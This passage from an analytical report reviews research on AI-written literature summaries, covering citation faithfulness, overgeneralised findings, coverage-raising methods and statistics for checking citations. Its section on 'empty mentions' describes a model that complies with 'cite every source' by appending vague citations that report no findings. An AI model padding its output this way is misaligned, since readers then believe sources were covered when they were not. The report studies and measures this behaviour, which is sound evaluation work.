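The paper's abstract describes this result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. But 57% is the rate at which the model cited altered documents in one condition, so it isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also excludes the roughly one-third of cases in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase.

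The results show that matching words can lead the model to cite a document, especially one on the right topic. They don't prove that the model answered from memory, because it could have taken the fact from one passage and cited another. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that confirming the cause would require examining the model's internal states. They tested only one, now old, model and didn't vary the number of documents.

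In research summaries, the risk that a cited paper doesn't support the claim is probably greatest when the paper disagrees with the common view. A model that relies on memory might state the usual conclusion and cite the paper because it discusses the same question. Checking the claim against the paper could catch that error. But if the paper agrees with the common view, the citation passes the check even if the model took nothing from the paper.

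### Stretched and shared findings

A summary can also misrepresent a study by leaving out its limits. Suppose a trial of 60 men under 40 finds that a drug lowered their blood pressure, and the summary states that the drug lowers blood pressure. The paper contains evidence for the claim, so a lenient judge might accept the citation, but the trial doesn't establish the effect in women or older people.

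*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the newest in the study date from early 2025.

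The clinical test found far less of this. By Zhang and colleagues' published counts, the models widened the relevant population in about 1.6% of claims with quotations and overstated the strength of a recommendation in about 4%. One reason may be that a guideline states which patients each recommendation applies to, while a research paper often describes its sample separately from its conclusion. The judge also gave each faulty claim only one label, so a claim that both added a detail and widened the population may have counted only as an addition. The two results therefore don't show that newer models have overcome the problem in research papers.

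Summaries of several studies can also wrongly report that the studies share a finding. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking models to list only items that appeared in more than one document. The lists got shorter, but the average share of incorrect items rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations.

The researchers then examined the errors by hand for sets of two documents. On the news articles, more than 70% of each model's errors were failures to follow the instructions, and at least 80% of those were points that appeared in only one document but were presented as common to both. Fabrications made up at most 2.4% of the errors. The study's headline figure of up to 75% "hallucinated" content needs the same caution, because it includes points that are true but off-topic or too vague.

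In a research summary, this error might appear as "several trials found the drug effective", with citations to papers 3, 8 and 14 when only paper 3 found an effect. An entailment model given all three papers together may accept the sentence despite the word "several", which makes its recall 1. Citation precision is more likely to expose the problem, because papers 8 and 14 don't support the claim on their own and the model accepts it without them. Precision is therefore 1/3.

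Models may also answer when the documents contain nothing relevant. Belem and colleagues asked about subtopics that none of the documents discussed and told the models to report that they had found nothing. GPT-4o still wrote a summary in up to 44% of cases. The models generally declined less often as the number of documents rose, so a larger input set may make missing evidence harder to detect.

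### How often do human authors get it wrong?

Fu and Schneider cite a meta-analysis of medical journals that found an error rate of 25.4%. A more recent meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations, including paraphrased claims. It estimates that 16.9% of the quotations were inaccurate and that about half of those errors (8.0% of all quotations) were major.

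The newer human estimate is near the top of the 3 to 18% range for AI answers based on research papers and below the failure rates of all the web agents. But this doesn't establish whether people or AI systems cite more accurately, because the human studies used different texts and definitions of error from the AI studies. An AI judge that rejects many good citations would also find more faults in human writing.

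The test by Xie and colleagues is a closer comparison because it applied the same automatic score to human and AI writing. The human-written sections were better supported than those GPT-5.5 wrote, whether its prompt was plain or stressed grounding. The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because the score used only abstracts and the human writers could cite details from the full papers.

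## What raises coverage, and what does it cost?

A higher output limit gives a summary room for more papers. A system can also try to raise coverage within the same limit by assigning each paper a place before it starts writing, dropping repeated points, summarising the papers in groups, or planning comparisons between them. Researchers tested these methods on different tasks and defined coverage differently, so their results don't show which method works best.

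### Giving each paper a place in advance

A model that writes a summary in one pass can leave out some of the papers. A writing plan that assigns papers to sentences can prevent this. Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review*, used plans that set the number of sentences, the number of words and the position of each citation. A plan for three papers might specify four sentences in 80 words, with paper 1 cited in the first sentence and papers 2 and 3 in the third. The model wrote a related-work section from the plan and the papers' abstracts.

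The researchers measured coverage as the share of generated sections that had the same number of citations as the human-written ones, not as a share of papers.

| Model | Coverage without / with a plan | Average words without / with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 59% / 83% | 285 / 191 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% / 68% | 294 / 203 |
| GPT-4 | 91% / 99% | 215 / 125 |

All three models did better with a plan, even though their output was shorter by about a third or more. GPT-3.5 improved the least, perhaps because it rarely followed the plan. It wrote the requested number of sentences in only 5% of cases, compared with 61% for GPT-4.

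The plans came from the human-written sections, so they already contained the authors' decisions about order, grouping and length. A user starting from a set of papers has no such plan. The researchers also had models write their own plans, but reported no coverage figures for that condition. GPT-4's overlap in wording with the human sections rose from 33.2 to 34.8 with its own plan and to 37.2 with one drawn from the human section.

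Texts written with a plan also had fewer unsupported statements. Six annotators compared texts about papers with three citations each and looked for content that did not appear in the abstracts. Where the annotators agreed, they found such content in 34 of 58 Llama 2 texts without a plan and 19 with one. For GPT-4, the number fell from 16 of 54 to 6. The planned texts may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter.

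These models are long out of date, and a newer test gives a different result. Xie and colleagues tested a workflow in which the model plans themes, writes a draft, checks its citation coverage and revises up to twice. When GPT-5.5 received exactly the papers the human authors had cited, it covered 88% of them with this workflow and 97% with a plain prompt. The support scores were almost the same, at 0.56 and 0.55. Planning also lowered coverage for the three other models in the test.

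The results may conflict because a plan by theme lets the model omit a paper that fits no theme well, while a plan that names every paper does not. GPT-5.5 also had little room to improve with about 25 abstracts. Neither study tested whether naming every paper helps a current model with 100 papers.

Survey-writing systems can assign papers to whole sections instead of sentences. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this before drafting, gives the writing model only the papers assigned to each part, and checks the citations after every paragraph. When the researchers removed the outline-driven writing and the checks, the share of citations that a program could match to a real paper fell from 99.6% to 61.0%. They removed both together, so the effect of the assignments alone is unknown, and they didn't measure source coverage.

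### Choosing varied points before writing

A system can also select content in a separate step before writing the summary. In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) first had a model break each document into short key points. A statistical method then selected a varied subset, and the model rewrote that subset as a summary.

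The method is a determinantal point process, which makes a set of points less likely to be chosen the more its members resemble one another. Take three points from three papers:

- A: The drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points.
- B: Blood pressure fell by about 8 points with the drug.
- C: Dizziness was more common with the drug.

Suppose the similarity between A and B is 0.9 and the similarity of each to C is 0.1, on a scale where identical points score 1. The method gives a pair with similarity s a weight of 1 − s², which is the determinant of the pair's similarity table. A and B get 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while A and C get 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, as do B and C. The method is therefore about five times as likely to pick either of the varied pairs as the near-duplicates A and B. For a larger set, the weight is the determinant of a larger table. The method can also give more weight to points that are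 relevant to a user's question.

The test used 245 sets of ten news articles, with each set covering a single event. Each set came with questions that different articles answered. "Source coverage" meant the share of these questions that a reader could answer correctly from the summary. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Model | Direct prompt | All key points | Points chosen by GPT-4o | Points chosen for variety |
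|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 35% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 54% | 57% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48% | 57% | 54% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 35% | 34% | 37% |

The full method raised coverage by 3 to 14 percentage points over a direct prompt. Much of the increase came from splitting the task into steps. For Claude and Llama, writing from all the key points produced most of the gain. Choosing key points for variety beat GPT-4o's own choices by 0.6 to 5.5 points, but it had no advantage for GPT-3.5 on a larger set of generated questions.

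For three of the four models, coverage rose without longer summaries. Claude's summaries differed in length between methods, so length may explain part of its result. The selection also reduced the effect of an article's position in the prompt, which had been strongest for GPT-4o and Llama.

For research papers, this method can raise the coverage of findings while lowering source coverage. If A and B come from two separate trials, a summary based on A and C omits the trial behind B. Merging A and B into one point with both citations, as Guan's news system does, would avoid this. Padmakumar and colleagues did not count citations or test research papers, so the size of this loss is unknown.

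### Summarising in layers

If the papers don't fit in one prompt, a system can summarise them in groups and then merge the summaries. For 40 papers, it might write five summaries of eight papers each, so each paper shares space with only seven others in the first step. But the merging model receives only these summaries, so it can't check a claim against the original paper. It may also drop a citation when it rewrites a sentence.

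Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested ways to pass original text up through the layers. They split single long documents, either legal case files or novels, into chunks of 8,000 tokens. In one version, the program numbered short passages within each chunk, and the model cited them after each sentence of its summary. The program then passed the most frequently cited passages to the next layer, either alongside the summary or in place of it. In another version, a smaller model trained for the task picked out key sentences.

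The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with legal documents first and novels second. Consistency is an automatic score for how well the summary matches the source text. Agreement measures how much the summary's facts overlap with those in an expert's summary, so it falls when the model misses important facts or reports minor ones instead.

| What the next layer receives | Consistency with the source | Agreement with the expert |
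|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 76.3 / 57.8 | 48.2 / 42.2 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 79.0 / 58.5 | 49.7 / 45.6 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 83.9 / 57.0 | 46.8 / 40.8 |
| Cited passages only | 85.8 / 78.4 | 40.6 / 21.8 |

Passing on only the cited passages gave the highest consistency but nearly halved agreement for novels. Passages use more words per event than summaries do, so fewer events fit. In a related version that passed on retrieved passages, a smaller Llama model recovered 2.3 points of agreement on legal documents and 4.6 on novels when the merging step could read four times as much text, but agreement remained lower than in the version that kept the summaries.

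The consistency score can also be misleading. The researchers checked the claims in several summaries of one novel by hand and found that 73% were correct with summaries and extracted sentences, 59% with summaries only, and 49% with extracted sentences only. Yet across the full set of novels, the automatic score was slightly higher for extracted sentences only than for summaries only.

Citing was the weakest of the tested ways to choose supporting text. But citations in a literature summary also have to link the final claims to papers, which the experiment didn't measure. The versions that used citations removed the markers from the intermediate summaries after using them. A system for research papers would have to keep each paper's original number through every merge. If the merging step instead numbers the five group summaries from 1 to 5, a reader can trace a claim only to a group of eight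 papers.

### Planning comparisons between papers

High source coverage can produce a list of paper descriptions with little to connect them. Li and Ouyang (2026) try to avoid this in *GRASP* by planning a related-work section around what the papers share.

One system sorts the papers by topic and has a model list the main steps of each paper's argument. When two papers contain similar steps, the model merges them into one shared point. The system then prunes the resulting network, keeping the shared points, the 20% of other points that lie on the most routes through the network, and whatever is needed to connect them. For example, if papers 4 and 9 both test a drug in older adults and paper 4 also describes its scheduling software, the system keeps the shared point and probably drops the software. Separately, the model labels every pair of papers as supporting each other, contrasting or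 neither. The writing model receives both the pruned network and these labels.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a program that labels a citation "dominant" if the paper is the main focus of its sentence and "reference" if it is peripheral. GPT-4o mini wrote the generated sections.

| | Human sections | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 24,753 | 39,788 | 36,237 |
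| Dominant citations | 255 | 880 | 423 |
| Reference citations | 594 | 940 | 796 |
| Dominant share | 30% | 48% | 35% |

Pruning cut dominant citations by about half and reference citations by 15%, which brought the mix close to that of human authors. The sections still had 46% more sentences than the human-written ones.

Pruning doesn't seem to have removed papers altogether. With pruning, the generated text correctly labeled 93% of the papers that were dominant in the human section and 98% of the peripheral ones, compared with 92% and 98% without it. A paper must appear in the text to be labeled correctly, so source coverage should be at least as high as these figures.

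Two oddities in the data make these results less certain. The table counts 849 citations in the human sections, but the paper elsewhere gives 8,467 cited papers for the same test set, so the counts may come from a small part of it. The generated sections also resemble the human ones suspiciously closely. They scored 77% for shared word pairs, while the best score in Agarwal and colleagues' test, which used different papers, was 9%. Text from the human sections may have leaked into the input or the evaluation.

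Both versions used the same extracted points, but the one without the network became a list of single-paper summaries, with 28% more citations per sentence than the human sections. The pruned version had 7% fewer. The study didn't test whether the cited papers supported the claims.

Labelling every pair of papers becomes expensive as the number of papers grows. Six papers form 15 pairs, 40 form 780, and 120 form 7,140. The average cost in the test was only about 2.5 cents per section, but most of those sections drew on few papers.

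### Adding a table of studies

A table with one row per paper includes every paper, even those the prose doesn't mention. It also makes omissions easy to notice, because a missing row leaves the table shorter than the input list. At 30 words per row, a table of 40 papers adds 1,200 words.

The evidence for this approach is indirect. In the weather study, the three tools filled in a table row for every article but left many articles out of their prose. However, they did the two tasks separately, and a limited search found no experiment that tested how a table changes the prose beside it.

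DeepSurvey builds comparison tables as working notes before it drafts a survey. Yang and colleagues tested the system without these tables, but they also removed the grouping of papers and the analysis of relationships. An AI judge's rating of the surveys' depth fell from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 10. The share of cited claims that were supported barely changed, from 63.0% to 63.6%, which is well within the variation between runs.

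A table could even reduce source coverage in the prose if the model leaves out papers that already have a row. A summary might then cite every paper but discuss only a few. Reporting coverage separately for the table and the prose would show this. Rows also don't explain whether the studies agree, so the summary still needs prose for that.

### Citing more often

Adding citations to more sentences doesn't ensure that more claims are supported. Yang and colleagues compared DeepSurvey with earlier survey-writing systems on 25 topics in five fields, including medicine and computer science. Every system used the same model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which also judged support. Recall here counts only claims with a citation.

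| System | Citations per sentence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyForge | 0.307 | 0.503 | 0.421 |
| DeepSurvey | 0.287 | 0.630 | 0.569 |
| AutoSurvey | 0.249 | 0.440 | 0.342 |

SurveyForge had the most citations per sentence, but its sources supported a smaller share of its claims than DeepSurvey's did. Multiplying citation density by precision gives a rough count of useful citations, about 16 per 100 sentences for DeepSurvey and 13 for SurveyForge. AutoSurvey had the lowest density and the lowest recall, so citing less often isn't a remedy either.

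AutoSurvey's rank for citation support depends on the judge. When GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash judged support, DeepSurvey still ranked first, AutoSurvey came second and SurveyForge third. The finding that SurveyForge cites more densely than DeepSurvey but with less support therefore also holds with these judges.

The systems also differ in how they find and read papers, so the comparison doesn't isolate density. Search quality seems to matter much more. When the researchers replaced DeepSurvey's search, which follows citations between papers, with a lookup in a fixed database, recall fell to 0.447. Using abstracts instead of notes on the full papers lowered it only to 0.600.

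DeepSurvey took about 23 minutes and cost $0.47 per survey. AutoSurvey took 14 minutes and cost $0.37, while SurveyForge took 15 minutes and cost $0.79. Within DeepSurvey, each additional citation was associated with about 1.6 seconds more running time and a fifth of a cent more in cost.

### Empty mentions

The easiest way to raise coverage is to tell the model to cite every source. But a model can comply by writing a normal summary and adding a sentence such as "Many other studies have examined this drug", followed by all the remaining citations. These are empty mentions, which name papers without reporting their findings.

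Suppose the 40-paper summary from the start of this report cites 18 papers and gives a finding from 14 of them. The model then adds a vague sentence saying that the other 22 also examined the drug. If they did, each paper supports the sentence, so ordinary support checks may not flag the added citations.

| Measure | Before the added sentence | After |
|---|---|---|
| Source coverage | 18/40 = 45% | 40/40 = 100% |
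| Citation recall | 12/20 = 60% | 13/21 = 62% |
| Papers with a reported and cited finding | 14/40 = 35% | 14/40 = 35% |

Citation recall rises slightly, and 22 citations that each support the sentence would also raise citation precision. Only the last measure shows that the reader has learned nothing new about the 22 papers.

To calculate this measure, an evaluator can write one question about each paper's main relevant result before reading the summary. A paper counts only if the summary answers its question correctly and cites the paper for that answer. Padmakumar and colleagues used a similar test in which a model wrote ten questions per news article, but they didn't require a citation. The questions must be about results, such as "Did blood pressure fall in this trial?", because a summary could answer "What was the study about?" without reporting any finding. If three trials had the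 same result, one sentence could answer the question for all three, so the measure doesn't penalise sensible grouping. The evaluator should leave papers with no relevant result out of the denominator and list them separately.

Simpler counts are less reliable. Human authors cited 94% of their papers only once, although Xie and colleagues suggest that a very high share of such papers may indicate shallow engagement. GPT-5.5 cited 55% of its papers only once with a plain prompt and 98% with the prompt that stressed grounding, yet the grounding prompt had the better support score. Peripheral citations aren't necessarily empty either, since they made up 70% of the human citations counted in the GRASP study. A sentence with 20 citations is worth checking, but it may report a finding that all 20 papers share.

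A better instruction would ask for one relevant result from each paper, although this takes more space than a list of citations.

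## How can a reader check a summary's coverage and attribution?

To check attribution, a reader can open the paper cited for each claim and see whether it supports the claim. This won't reveal papers that the summary omits, so a reader who needs to rely on the summary also has to check coverage by looking for each input paper in it. The coverage check can't replace the first one because it doesn't test whether the claims are right.

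*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes an automatic test for omissions. Because an omitted fact leaves no passage in the summary to verify, the test alters the source. A program replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures whether a language model assigns the same summary a lower likelihood. If the likelihood barely changes, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact. The test became much less accurate when the researchers reworded the source without changing its meaning, so its results depend partly on wording.

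Omissions are also hard to notice from reading the summary. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests AI judges of research agents, includes an example about whether stimulating housing reduces brain inflammation in mice. The original text reported relevant findings from a review and an experiment. The researchers deleted these findings, leaving only a remark that the search had mostly returned studies of ageing. The shortened text still reads like a fair account of limited evidence.

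### Accounting for every paper

The reader first saves the list of titles the system received and merges duplicate versions. If an agent found the papers, the reader needs its log of opened documents, because the agent's reference list may leave some out. The reader then gives each paper a status. The counts below are invented for the 40-paper example from the start of this report.

| Status | How to recognise it | Papers |
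|---|---|---|
| Cited | The text has a marker for the paper | 18 |
| Used but uncited | The text reports the paper's finding without citing the paper | 4 |
| Excluded with a reason | The system names the paper and gives a reason that the paper confirms | 10 |
| Unexplained | None of the above | 8 |

Source coverage is still 45%, but only eight papers, or 20%, are unaccounted for, and the reader should look at those first. Labeling a paper "used but uncited" is a judgment about content, since the model may have taken the finding from another paper that reports the same thing.

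*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance accompanying the reporting standard for systematic reviews, includes an example of useful reasons for excluding studies. The example lists seven excluded studies and notes, for instance, that two of them compared stenting, a treatment outside the review's scope. A reader can confirm such a reason from an abstract, but "less relevant" is too vague to check. The guidance also recommends listing potentially relevant studies whose full text the reviewers couldn't obtain. A user can ask the model why it excluded a paper, but it may generate a plausible reason that played no part in the selection, so the reader still has to compare the reason with the paper.

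A detailed prompt can make a summary easier to check without making its list of sources complete. Al Kalbani and colleagues told their three tools to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles, and to end with a ledger giving each claim's supporting sources, any contradicting sources and the remaining uncertainty. Codex still left 75 of the 102 articles uncited. A ledger organised by claim leaves out any article that contributed no claim, so a user who wants to find omissions would do better to request a list organised by paper.

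### Checking a sample of citations

To check attribution, the reader pairs each claim with every paper cited for it, so a claim marked [3–7] produces five pairs. The reader then picks pairs at random, reads the relevant passage in each paper, and records whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. If several papers jointly support a claim, the reader should also judge them together, because sound citations will look partial when judged separately. The pairs should be random because a reader who checks only the opening paragraphs, which are the easiest to check, may see only the most general claims.

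Studies of human citation errors use a similar scale. Baethge and Jergas distinguish major errors, where the source doesn't support the claim at all, from minor ones. One minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A claim about Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, was a major error because the cited sources never mentioned it. In the seven studies that measured agreement between checkers, the average kappa was 0.73, so two careful readers will sometimes disagree.

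Spitale and Germani (2026) write in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that the pages cited by 14 language models were relevant more than 80% of the time. Their source, *Cited but Not Verified*, only partly supports this claim. It reports relevance above 80% for 11 of the models and between 61% and 69% for the other three.

Suppose a reader checks 30 random pairs and finds no failures. The summary may still contain some. If a share p of all pairs fail, the chance that n random pairs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, a sample of 30 would be clean 21% of the time, so a clean sample says little against a failure rate of 5%. With p = 10%, it would be clean only 4% of the time. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

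(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30, this gives 9.5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the drug is harmless. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by n.

| Pairs checked, with no failures | Upper 95% bound | Rule of three |
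|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

One failure in a sample of 30 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 14.9%, and three raise it to 23.9%. The reader also has to decide in advance whether partial support counts as a failure. Suppose 24 pairs have full support and six have partial support. If only citations with no support count as failures, the bound is 9.5%. Counting partial support as well makes the sample's failure rate 20% and raises the bound to 36%.

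A reader who finds no errors in a sample can compare that result with human error rates. Baethge and Jergas estimate an overall error rate of 16.9% for medical papers. At that rate, a sample of 30 pairs would be free of errors only about once in 260 attempts, so a clean sample is good evidence that the summary is more accurate than that. Their estimate for major errors is 8.0%. At that rate, a sample of 30 would contain no major errors 8% of the time, so 30 pairs aren't quite enough to rule that rate out.

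The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the text. If a summary has only 60 pairs, checking half of them gives a tighter bound. A sample of 30 would miss all the faulty pairs 5.6% of the time if there were four and 2.6% of the time if there were five, so if the sample has no faults, the upper bound is four in 60, or 6.7%. Checking every pair may be simplest for a short summary. Baethge and Jergas found an average of 1.56 quotations per reference, and at that rate a text that cites 18 papers would have about 28 pairs.

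The bound also depends on how well the reader checks. When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a reader notices only 80% of faulty citations, finding none in a sample of 30 gives a bound of about 12%. Automatic judges can save time, but their verdicts vary widely, so a reader should confirm at least some of them. The result applies only to that summary. To assess the tool that wrote it, the reader would need pairs from many summaries.

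The same arithmetic applies to omissions when the input list is too long to check in full. If a summary leaves 300 papers uncited, and a reader checks 30 of them and finds none relevant, the other 270 could still include more than 25 relevant papers.

### A misleading summary with accurate citations

Suppose a user gives a model ten trials of a blood-pressure drug, all equally large and well run. Four find a clear effect and six find none.

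| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in blood pressure, in points | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Cited in the summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

According to the summary, the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points in one trial [1], by 7 in two others [2, 4] and by 6 in a fourth [3]. Every claim has a citation, and every cited trial fully supports its claim, so claim coverage, citation recall and citation precision are all 100%. A reader who checks every citation will find no errors and will expect a fall of about 7 points, but the average over all ten trials, including the six that the summary omits, is 2.8 points.

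Going through the input list exposes the problem, because six trials have no status except "unexplained". Noting each paper's result next to its status also helps. All four cited trials found an effect, and none of the six omitted trials did. A random selection of four trials from the ten would have had a 1 in 210 chance of being exactly these four. The omission could still be legitimate if, for example, the six trials had used too low a dose, but the summary would need to include that reason.

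Adding "Six further trials also tested the drug [5–10]" would raise source coverage to 100%, but the sentence gives no results, so the reader would still expect a fall of 7 points.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) had annotators assess clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that the summaries tended to present the results favourably. Each summary covered one trial, so the study doesn't show whether models also leave out whole trials that found no effect.

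### Correcting for what an agent chose to read

A deep research agent can produce the same kind of distortion before it starts writing. If it opens a supportive study early, it may search for similar ones and stop before it finds contrary evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use the few documents an agent opened to estimate what a fixed pool of documents shows as a whole.

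The method gives each document a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence and estimates the average score of the whole pool. Before the search, a statistical model predicts a score for every document, including those the agent will never open. When the agent opens a document, the method compares the actual score with the prediction. It gives this error more weight the less likely the agent was to choose that document. When an agent can stop early, the method also gives extra weight to rounds that the search was unlikely to reach.

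In the ten-trial example, the four trials with an effect score 1 and the other six score 0, so the pool average is 0.40. Suppose the model predicts 0.50 for every trial, and the agent picks one trial in each of four rounds, with repeats allowed. Each trial with an effect has a 20% chance of being picked in each round, twice the 10% chance under even selection, so its error gets a weight of 0.5. Each of the others has a 3.3% chance, a third of the chance under even selection, so its error gets a weight of 3.

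| Trials picked | Plain average | Prediction plus correction | With 55% of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with an effect | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Three with, one without | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Two with, two without | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.16 |

Over many searches, the fully corrected estimate averages 0.40, which is the right answer. In a single short search it can be far off, because one unlikely pick changes it a lot. The researchers therefore applied only about 55% of the correction in their main test, which makes the estimate steadier but no longer right on average.

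That test used 200 questions from a collection of medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies, or about 16 per question. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each searched for four rounds. The researchers changed the order of the studies to see how much the order affected each estimate, but they didn't deliberately vary the number of candidates.

| Estimate | Average error | Change between supporting-first and opposing-first order |
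|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the studies read | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 |
| Prediction with the full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 |
| Prediction with the reduced correction | 0.158 | 0.148 |

The reduced correction lowered the error by 9.2% and the effect of order by 39.4% compared with the plain average. The full correction was worse than no correction on both measures. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from pulling the estimate towards a fixed prediction, which makes any method less sensitive to order.

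Xiao and colleagues tested this in 28 settings by comparing their method with simple shrinkage towards a prediction. When the two methods had equal error, theirs was less sensitive to order in ten settings, with no clear difference in the other 18. When the two were equally sensitive to order, theirs had lower error in three settings and higher error in ten. Its advantage came mostly from a dataset of debate claims. The paper's much larger headline reductions, 60.1% in error and 87.2% in the effect of order, also come from debate claims, not systematic reviews.

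The method needs a fixed pool and a record of how likely the agent was to choose each document, and readers of a finished report rarely have either. If the agent can't reach part of the pool, the method gives only a range. For example, if the seven trials it can reach average 0.40 and it can't reach the other three, the pool average could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.58. The method also estimates a simple average of directions, so a small, weak study counts as much as a large, careful one.

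A user who supplied the papers can score the direction of each result and compare the average for the cited papers with the average for all the papers. In the ten-trial example, these averages are 1.0 and 0.4. The user doesn't need a statistical correction, because every paper is available.

### Coverage, depth and warrant

Spitale and Germani want tools to make part of this checking easier by reporting three measures with every summary:

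- **Coverage** is the proportion of claims that link to a source. This is claim coverage, not source coverage.
- **Depth** is the effort it takes to get from a claim to the passage behind it. A link to a forty-page report scores worse than a link to the relevant paragraph.
- **Warrant** is whether the source supports the claim once the reader gets there.

The proposal rests on an argument about how far a summary can be shortened. The article's title refers to a Douglas Adams novel in which a computer gives the answer 42 and nobody remembers the question. Spitale and Germani describe the value of a summary as:

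value = recovery × usability ÷ cost

Recovery is how much of the source material a reader can reconstruct, and effort is the attention that reading takes. Usability is close to 1 as long as the text states the conditions under which its claims hold. Below a certain length, the text omits those conditions and usability drops sharply. The figures below are invented.

| Length | Recovery | Usability | Minutes to read | Value |
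|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 500 words | 0.6 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.24 |
| 100 words | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If usability didn't matter, the 100-word version would be best, with a value of 0.6. The length at which usability drops sharply depends on the reader's purpose. Someone deciding whether to open a paper needs only the direction of its result, but someone writing a clinical guideline also needs to know which patients the trial included. A summary with links can be shorter because readers can find the missing conditions in the source.

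Spitale and Germani are most concerned about summaries being reused for purposes they weren't written for. A researcher may save a short summary made for screening papers, and a colleague may later use it in a grant proposal. They stress that this is a prediction, since nobody has tracked an AI summary from its original question to its later uses. Their closest evidence is a 2009 study, done before language models, that examined the citations around a single claim and found distortions in eight of nine funded grant applications.

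They think the main objection to their argument is that critics compare AI summaries with expert ones when the alternative is often to read nothing, and that even a summary that overstates a finding may be better than nothing. They add that AI sometimes does as well as experts. In one study, ten physicians judged the best models' summaries of clinical texts equal to experts' summaries in 45% of cases and better in 36%.

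They reply that how much a text can be shortened depends on the task. A summary used for screening can be very short, and physicians can fill in missing clinical context themselves. But the conditions of a research finding are part of the finding, so a summary that omits them may report something the study didn't find.

The reply explains why success at screening doesn't show that short summaries are safe for other purposes, but it doesn't fully address how they compare with reading nothing. In the formula, a summary's value can't fall below zero, so the worst summary is no worse than none. Yet a doctor who reads the ten-trial summary might switch patients to a drug that does little, while a doctor who had read nothing would have left the treatment unchanged. To account for this harm, the formula would need to allow negative values.

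### What the three measures miss

The ten-trial summary would score perfectly on coverage and warrant, and it could score well on depth if each citation marker linked to the right results table. None of the three measures would reveal the six uncited trials, because they all start from the claims in the summary.

A tool could fill this gap by reporting how many documents it read, how many it cited and which ones it did not cite. Like the three proposed measures, this doesn't require knowing the reader's question, although judging whether an omission matters does. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measure the share of listed sources that go uncited, which could serve this purpose if it covered every document the system read.

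The proposal also doesn't give a unit for depth, though a tool could report how many words a reader must search to find the evidence. Warrant depends on who or what judges support, so anyone who publishes a warrant figure should say who or what judged it. A tool could raise its coverage score by deleting uncited sentences, even if they contain important qualifications.

People may not use the extra information they are given. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. For every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The questions were about general knowledge, and nobody had told the students to check the references.

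In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that supports checks in both directions. It splits the papers and the AI's answer into separate claims and matches them. Readers can see which of the answer's claims lack a match, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer includes or omits. A bar shows the share of these relevant claims that the answer includes. The researchers call this share "claim coverage", but it measures how much of the papers' content reaches the answer, while Spitale and Germani's coverage measures the opposite direction.

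In a study of PaperTrail, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written texts of about 300 words based on four papers about Mars missions. Each participant used PaperTrail for one task and an interface with ordinary source links for the other. With PaperTrail, average trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants did not edit the text more. The similarity between the original and edited versions, where 1 means no edits, was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

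The similarity score measures how much people edited, not whether they fixed the right things. Correcting a single wrong number would barely change the score. Participants also had only about 20 minutes per task, had to learn a new interface, and rated PaperTrail as harder to use. The list of omissions may be incomplete, because in separate tests the program found only 62% to 88% of the claims in existing datasets.
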